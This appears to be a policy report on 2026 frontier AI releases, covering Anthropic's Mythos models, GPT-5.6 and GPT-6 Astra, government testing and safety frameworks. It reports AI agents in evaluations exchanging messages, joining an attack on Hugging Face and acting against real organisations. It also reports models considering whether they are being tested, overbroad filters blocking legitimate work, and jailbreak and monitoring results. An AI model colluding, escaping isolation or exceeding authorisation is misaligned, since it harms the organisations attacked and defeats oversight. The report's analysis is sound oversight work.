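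Some critics objected to the word "aligned". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, compared the model to the cleverest candidate ever to sit imperial China's civil service exam, in a reaction collected by thezvi. Such a candidate would write superb essays on Confucian ethics because he could predict what the examiners wanted. Anthropic's evidence gives this objection some weight. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, the company found signs in the model's internal activity that it was privately considering whether it was in a test. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough, together with its other evidence, to trust its overall picture. That is reasonable for the model's typical behaviour, but less reassuring about the rare failures, most of which had come to light in real use.

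### The software flaws behind the decision

Anthropic restricted the model largely because it was good at finding software flaws and building exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete attack.

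Standard tests were no longer hard enough to measure the model's hacking ability. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved them every time. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model could do, so Anthropic's researchers turned to real software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an attack overnight and had a complete, working one by morning. This matters for a release decision because the need for rare expertise had previously limited how many people could carry out such attacks.

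The clearest comparison came from tests on the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, though, and almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

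Outside testers also found large gains. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had weak security and no active defenders. The model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic warned that these results were a lower bound because the model kept improving when given more computation. This caution was justified, since Mythos Preview later completed UK AISI's simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next Mythos model.

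The public could check only a small part of this in April. Anthropic had found thousands of serious software flaws, but more than 99% of them were still unfixed, and describing those would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the unpublished documents. Once a document is released, anyone can check that it matches its hash, which would show that Anthropic had written it by April. Until then, nobody can judge its contents. The researchers also asked professional security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

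### Access for defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme for the limited release. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but didn't block suspicious requests, because a filter that stopped attackers would often have stopped defenders too.

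Defenders and attackers need much the same skill, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expected models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thought attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies released them carelessly. How much the head start helps depends on how fast people can repair software, and in April repairs were far behind discoveries of flaws. By June, Anthropic had expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. More partners can fix more software, but access could leak from any of them.

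In the card's section on the release decision, Anthropic wrote that "we" had decided on this arrangement. It said the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment, but it didn't say who decided to keep Mythos Preview from the public.

### A decision the policy didn't require

In a footnote to the same section, Anthropic stated that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under version 3 of that policy, the company had assessed the danger from known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and AI that automates research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The policy had no separate category for cyberattacks, and it would have allowed Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview to the public.

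According to thezvi, it "should be alarming" that the policy hadn't caught the danger, especially as Anthropic already knew about Mythos Preview when it issued version 3. But thezvi was also somewhat reassured that Anthropic held the model back anyway. Both reactions make sense, because the company's written rules missed a serious danger, but people at the company noticed it and gave up potential sales. Outsiders can't rely on that happening again, since releasing the model wouldn't have broken the policy.

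Anthropic has another set of rules, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which does cover cyberattacks. A model in the lower of its two risk levels gives meaningful technical help but still depends on people to complete large operations. A model in the upper level runs whole operations by itself, develops new methods of attack and adapts to keep its access. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 in the lower level, although it was slightly better than Mythos Preview on most of the company's cyber tests. The upper threshold is therefore beyond the point at which Anthropic was worried enough to withhold Mythos Preview. This makes the omission of cyberattacks from the Responsible Scaling Policy look less like a simple gap between two documents and supports the more critical reading.

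Another of the policy's judgements was becoming harder for outsiders to check: whether a model has reached the threshold for AI that compresses two years of research progress into one. Anthropic combined many test scores into a single measure of ability and found that its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the period. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that human research had caused the speed-up. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal valuable research. It gave outside reviewers more of those details. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

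### The risk report published the same day

Anthropic published its February *Risk Report* (2026) on the 24th, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. Because of the timing, critics asked whether the report should have covered the new model. METR later reviewed part of the report.

The policy required a risk report to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determined that it posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic's 24-hour review had just found no coherent harmful goals, so leaving the model out may have been within the rules. But the review was Anthropic's first of its kind, and the company held it because it was worried about the model's abilities. Readers could reasonably have expected the report to at least mention a stronger model that the company was about to start using internally.

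The fullest critique, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic was late to publish a discussion its own policy required. If the company publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk assessment. Anthropic published this discussion on 7 April, in the system card and in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". By then, many partners had been using the model for several weeks. The critique argues that if giving access to 40 more organisations was a public deployment, then so was giving it earlier to companies that run much of the internet. The policy didn't define "public deployment". Anthropic could reply that neither release was public and that it published the discussion voluntarily,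 but it cited the rule in the system card.

The policy set a separate deadline for internal models: 30 days after Anthropic determined that a model posed significant extra risk. By 7 April, staff had been using Mythos Preview for 42 days. But the policy didn't say when Anthropic had to make this determination, so Anthropic met the deadline if it made the determination after early March or never made it. The critique called this case unclear. It also acknowledged that much of its argument was nitpicking, and said the real worry was a company that couldn't reliably follow its own checklist.

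The critique includes no reply from Anthropic, only an imagined version of the company's defence. The closest thing to an answer in the card is Anthropic's admission that it hadn't understood how risky the early versions were. That might explain why the company made no determination in February. It also shows a weakness in the rule, since the time limit starts only when the company notices the risk.

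Anthropic was more open about unreleased models in its next risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had described an internal model it didn't plan to release. Mowshowitz wrote that this model was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and that the report also covered another internal model broadly similar to the Mythos models. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

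### Whether cost and publicity played a part

Another view is that Mythos Preview was also too expensive to offer to everyone. Once their free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June, Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Mythos 5, which it described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. If these prices reflect what the models cost to run, a general release in April would have used a lot of scarce computing power. Anthropic was still short of capacity in June, when it planned to include its new public model in subscriptions for only two weeks and bring it back once there was enough capacity.

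Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, however, and the only reason Anthropic gave was the model's abilities. Cost also can't explain why Anthropic vetted customers and confined them to security work. A company that was only short of computing power could have charged high prices or limited how much each customer used. Cost probably made the decision easier, but the evidence of danger is strong enough to explain it on its own.

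Some sceptics saw the emphasis on safety as marketing, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the June release. Anthropic surely gained attention from having a model too dangerous to sell. But thezvi pointed out that a bluff would soon have backfired, because Anthropic had identified real flaws and persuaded some of the world's largest technology companies to take part. UK AISI, which had no product to sell, also found the model unusually capable.

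### Claude Fable 5, nine weeks later

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and that model was more dangerous than Mythos Preview. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model then on general sale.

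The protection around the model had changed. In Fable 5, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. If something looks suspicious, a separate AI model helps decide whether to block the request. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and some work on building rival frontier models. Anthropic reported that the filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

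When Anthropic tested the filters on 410 attempts at a hacking benchmark, they flagged 407, but nobody was trying to evade them. To test them against people who were, the company paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the filters across many kinds of request. These testers found none in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI made progress towards one during a brief first test. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but possible.

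Criminals and hostile governments could spend far more than a thousand hours attacking a product open to everyone. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it hopes to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that it can detect the attacker first. To help detect attackers, it now keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses. In April it wanted safeguards that could "reliably prevent misuse", but it didn't announce a score they had to reach, either then or at the launch. Readers can see the test results but can't tell how bad they would have had to be to delay the release.

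Launching early had another drawback for users. To save time, Anthropic deliberately made the filters too broad, so at first Opus 4.8 handled most questions about biology and chemistry. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, two of three teams of general biologists using the underlying model had outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic judged that the model was still below its threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but found this much less clear than for earlier models. As with cyberattacks, it added protections before its own threshold required them, in this case by restricting access.

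Anthropic also had to revise the Fable 5 card twice. On 11 June it rewrote parts about the filter on AI development, because it had changed how the filter worked. On 25 June it corrected the executive summary, which for 16 days had rated alignment risk "low" although the full analysis said "very low". Anthropic listed both changes at the front of the card, so readers can see what changed and when.

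Access to both models stopped on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and Anthropic later restored it. The company has continued to offer a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was generally available while Claude Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals, who can apply for the one that suits their work.

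## GPT-5.6: a release that waited for the US government

Anthropic itself chose to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but in late June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, its next flagship model, to a small group of partners first. OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the partners got it.

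### What CAISI can test and what it can't stop

The US government has tested companies' models by agreement since 2024. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements that August, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

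The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what this testing can find. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that it at first thought attackers couldn't use. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate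 the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early, but the version it attacked was already on sale.

UK AISI got deeper access when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software, enforcement and filters in response.

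But neither body can block a release under these arrangements. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) noted in April that companies don't have to listen to government testers. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it released the model even though UK AISI hadn't been able to verify the final version. Transformer concluded that companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. CAISI is also short of money. Its operating budget is $15 million, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says it needs $84 million a year.

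### The order of 2 June

President Trump set out a larger role for the government in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days.

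In the order's text, the 30 days come before the company gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month if a company followed every step. News reports often described the period as the last 30 days before a public release.

Trump's order also specifies that its section on AI releases does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the order does not change agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic.

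### How Anthropic lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that both were now under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic employees who weren't US citizens. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, saying it had to in order to comply. Presumably it had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign.

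An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Later reports identified the company as Amazon. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It described the jailbreak as narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic also said researchers could get the same behaviour from three other models, including GPT-5.5, according to Techopedia.

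If Anthropic was right about the other models, restricting only its own would have done little to stop attackers. But a jailbreak is more dangerous on a more capable model, and Anthropic had concluded that someone could break Fable 5's safeguards with enough effort.

*Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Mythos 5 returned only to some US organisations, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update* (Coleman, 2026). In exchange for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, work with officials on protocols and make Fable 5's filters stricter. Techopedia reports that CAISI checked the retrained filter and found that it blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of attempts.

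That is a good result against one technique, but attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic's monitoring might catch that person before they succeed, but the published figure covers only the filter, not how well the two worked together.

It is also unclear why the controls ended when they did. On 12 June the official had told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Trump's order had set 2 July as the deadline for the first steps in that work. The government may have relented because the filter had improved, because its own systems had, or both. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed scale for jailbreak severity might have prevented it. Anthropic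 has since begun work on such a scale with the government, Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

### A preview for about 20 partners

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI had been working with the administration on their release since before Anthropic's shutdown. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked for the release to be limited. On Wednesday 24 June, Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The same day, Altman told staff that OpenAI would release a limited preview because the government had asked for one, The Information reported.

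Axios' source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it now treated such models this way. If so, the policy was new, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, and Transformer had judged that model only slightly less capable of cyberattacks than Mythos Preview.

The preview opened on Friday 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government who the partners were, but it didn't say how many. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* and The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* both put the number at about 20.

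Accounts differ on who chose the customers who got access. Tech Brew's *OpenAI's government chaperone*, citing The Information, reported that the government was "approving access customer by customer". But OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names and the government gave feedback. These two arrangements may have differed little in practice. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had turned down a request to pause and had then lost the use of its two best models.

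OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, and shouldn't become the long-term default. It agreed to it because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. On Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced on X that all three models would launch that Thursday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Afterwards, Altman called the process "very productive".

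### What OpenAI disclosed about the model

OpenAI published one system card with the preview and another, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on launch day. OpenAI treated all three models as High, but not Critical, for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but it didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI warned that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

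OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The figure doesn't show how much of the blocked activity was harmless. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would hinder some legitimate users, and the preview was partly a test of how often that happened. The company had also planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the launch, so it would probably have needed some of the extra time anyway.

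OpenAI ran what it calls a deployment simulation to predict how Sol would behave in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who had allowed this use of their data, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. Software then labelled the bad replies. Forbidden sexual content rose from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07%, while bad replies about mental health fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI counted both changes as real using a lenient statistical test, which would flag about one category in ten by chance if nothing had changed. The method's advantage over invented test questions is that it uses real conversations, but it covers only one reply at a time.

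OpenAI also disclosed that in programming tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user had asked for, though this remained rare.

### What the public could learn about the government's review

The public learned much less about the government's review than about OpenAI's own tests. The card's table of contents lists sections on work by UK AISI and Apollo Research, but none on CAISI. The US government published no results, so outsiders can't tell whether its testers found anything OpenAI had missed, or whether OpenAI changed the model because of their tests.

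The government also didn't publish a standard that the model had to meet. During the preview, *What Should Be Done*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that nobody knew the requirements, including the officials applying them. It predicted that without a standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. That prediction was too pessimistic, since they approved GPT-5.6 within two weeks, but the approval didn't show what the next company would have to do.

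It is unclear who, if anyone, approved the release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cited an Axios report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. But on 7 July the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. That statement is consistent with a voluntary process, in which the company decides whether to release the model and the government only declines to object. It also means that no official has to defend the decision if it turns out badly.

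Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, described the result to Fortune as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Kahn wrote that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along. A formal licensing system would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal. Without either, a company can't show that the administration treated it unfairly out of dislike, or that it earned its release rather than getting it through favour.

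### A framework the public can't read

The framework was supposed to replace this ad hoc process. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't publish it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official acknowledged that the materials were unclassified but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

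Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), it covers closed models (whose parameters the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the company limits its own employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government take part.

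The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Checking them before release would be especially valuable, because developers can't withdraw them afterward and users can strip out their safeguards. The case for leaving them out is that the best closed models have been more capable, and that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which a voluntary American review wouldn't reach. Kahn expected that within months an open model would match Mythos at building attacks.

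There are good reasons to keep parts of the review secret. If the test questions were published, attackers could learn which methods work, and companies could train their models to pass. Companies also want their trade secrets protected, and Trump's order promised them confidentiality. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for Congress by the Congressional Research Service, warns that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

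These reasons don't explain why the public can't know which office runs the review or what happens when a model fails. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included the progressive Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. In August, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) had reported a related concern that companies that hadn't been briefed might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

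### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump published a further set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Reports from December list SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead of xAI.

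Unlike the framework, the Accord is public. It mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised internal controls, internal and outside audits, and board oversight.

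In early December, officials met the six companies and set deadlines. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards.

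The commitments are voluntary, so no law requires the companies to meet the dates, although the White House has considered making them binding. The framework for testing models before release is also voluntary. Export controls and the state disclosure laws are mandatory.

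## GPT-6 Astra: released at its maker's highest risk level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship after GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3 September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, the higher of the two capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it added protections. On launch day it published a full system card and a one-page safety overview.

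### The Hugging Face break-in and the delay

The trouble began in July, when agents running on models other than Astra broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents on difficult exercises from ExploitGym, a set of 869 exercises in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

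Agents also misbehaved in tests run by other organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had reached the public internet during evaluations by UK AISI and others, and said the reduced safeguards in those tests didn't reflect ordinary use.

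After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it better isolated its training systems and expanded its monitoring. On Friday 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and said government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. It did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

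On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

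Standard tests did little to help OpenAI decide this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have memorized some of the answers. In one exercise it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than Sol on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

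The best evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised the work for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then noticed that the test copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

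Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This second finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's browser trial, unless the two tests used different targets or gave the model different amounts of time and help.

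The threshold also refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system, so its finding was cautious. That seems right, since a mistaken Critical rating causes some delay and a missed one could do much more harm. Later evidence supports the finding. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security review of its design and had no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI announced in December that Astra had solved it, with the model's cyber safeguards disabled.

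### How the framework allowed a release

Critical is OpenAI's highest risk level. A model that reaches it must have safeguards during development, and OpenAI can still sell it after judging that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Astra, OpenAI had to guard against attacks directed by malicious users. It also had to guard against attacks that Astra might launch without being asked, both inside the company and after release.

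OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra, restricted access to them and monitored every internal use in which the model could operate tools. The monitoring system can page staff, who can stop the work. Astra also had to pass alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before employees could widely use it as a coding agent.

For the public version, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. It refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Accounts that look risky get a version with stricter limits. A new monitoring system checks the model's reasoning and actions, and can halt a task that seems to go beyond what the user authorised. In ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the user may then be able to review the action, but a task running through the developer interface simply stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt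 legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI released Astra's most advanced security functions in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would get them first, followed by other defenders through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI access programme. Everyone else got Astra with those functions restricted. OpenAI was relying much more on refusals and filters to keep dangerous abilities out of reach than Anthropic had in April, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public entirely.

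One sentence in the card describes who decided to release the model. According to that sentence, a confidential Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination that these safeguards are sufficient". It doesn't name any individuals or make clear whether the advisory group recommended release without conditions.

### The one-page overview and the full card

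OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points, which also open the system card. It uses very few numbers.

| Subject | In the overview | Added in the card | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hacking ability | Astra meets the Critical threshold, and OpenAI has strengthened its protections | Results of each test, the hours each expert trial took, and a warning about remembered answers | How many real targets the experts tried, and how often Astra failed |
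| 2. Jailbreaks | Astra is "significantly more robust" than Sol | Half the prompts in the fixed test came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used in training | How often real attackers would succeed |
| 3. Alignment | Roughly half as many serious flags as Sol in over 54,000 simulated tasks | 34 flags against 73, and how often each model's reasoning mentioned a possible test | How many serious actions the monitor missed |
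| 4. Monitoring | OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra with tools | How well monitors caught sabotage and deliberate underperformance in tests | The monitor's record with ordinary customers, which could begin only at launch |
| 5. Readable reasoning | Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's | Detection rates, comparisons with older models and UK AISI's measurements | How much further decline OpenAI would accept |
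| 6. Browsing and office work | Astra is "significantly less likely" to take harmful or unauthorised actions | Bad outcomes in 3.0% of tests with the default settings, against 8.0% for Sol | The number of tests behind the percentages |
| 7. High-risk conversations | Safer answers, fewer needless refusals and more consistent limits for users under 18 | A warning that the tests use unusually difficult cases | How often ordinary users would get an unsafe answer |

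The extra detail sometimes makes an improvement look smaller. OpenAI ran the office tests with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval. Without the policy, bad outcomes fell from 18.8% for Sol to 3.4% for Astra, a drop of 82%. With the policy, which customers get by default, the drop was about 63%. The policy did not reduce Astra's leaks of private data, which occurred in 4.3% of the relevant tests without it and 4.5% with it.

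The jailbreak comparison needs a similar correction. OpenAI built the fixed set of prompts by using attack programs to search for ways past its older models. Sol was bound to do badly on them, so Astra's lead partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. Astra also did better against attackers that adapted to its answers, which is fairer evidence of progress. These tests did not include the filters that surround the model in the public product.

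In the overview, OpenAI didn't mention that it also rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons. The card reports scores above the warning level on three of four laboratory tests. On 322 questions about fixing virology experiments, Astra got 55.8% right, while the warning level, based on strong human experts, was 31%. On another set of 60 questions, Astra scored 63.3%, below the warning level of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Astra's true ability is probably somewhere in between, so a company that looked only at the first score might underestimate what the model knows.

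More importantly, the overview gives the good result without mentioning evaluation awareness, which OpenAI discusses at length in the card. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of what its alignment tests could establish. The card now includes a warning, absent from the overview, that a test without failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should weigh such results together with the signs of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

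### What the fall in serious flags is worth

To predict how Astra would behave in Codex, OpenAI ran a deployment simulation like the one for GPT-5.6, this time with 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. Astra and Sol each redid the last turn of every task, while another AI system simulated the tools they called. A monitor then rated each result's severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

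Astra received 34 flags at severity 3, or one in about 1,600 tasks. Sol received 73, or one in about 740. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. If the flags were independent of one another, Astra's true rate of severity 3 flags would probably be between about 30% and 69% lower than Sol's.

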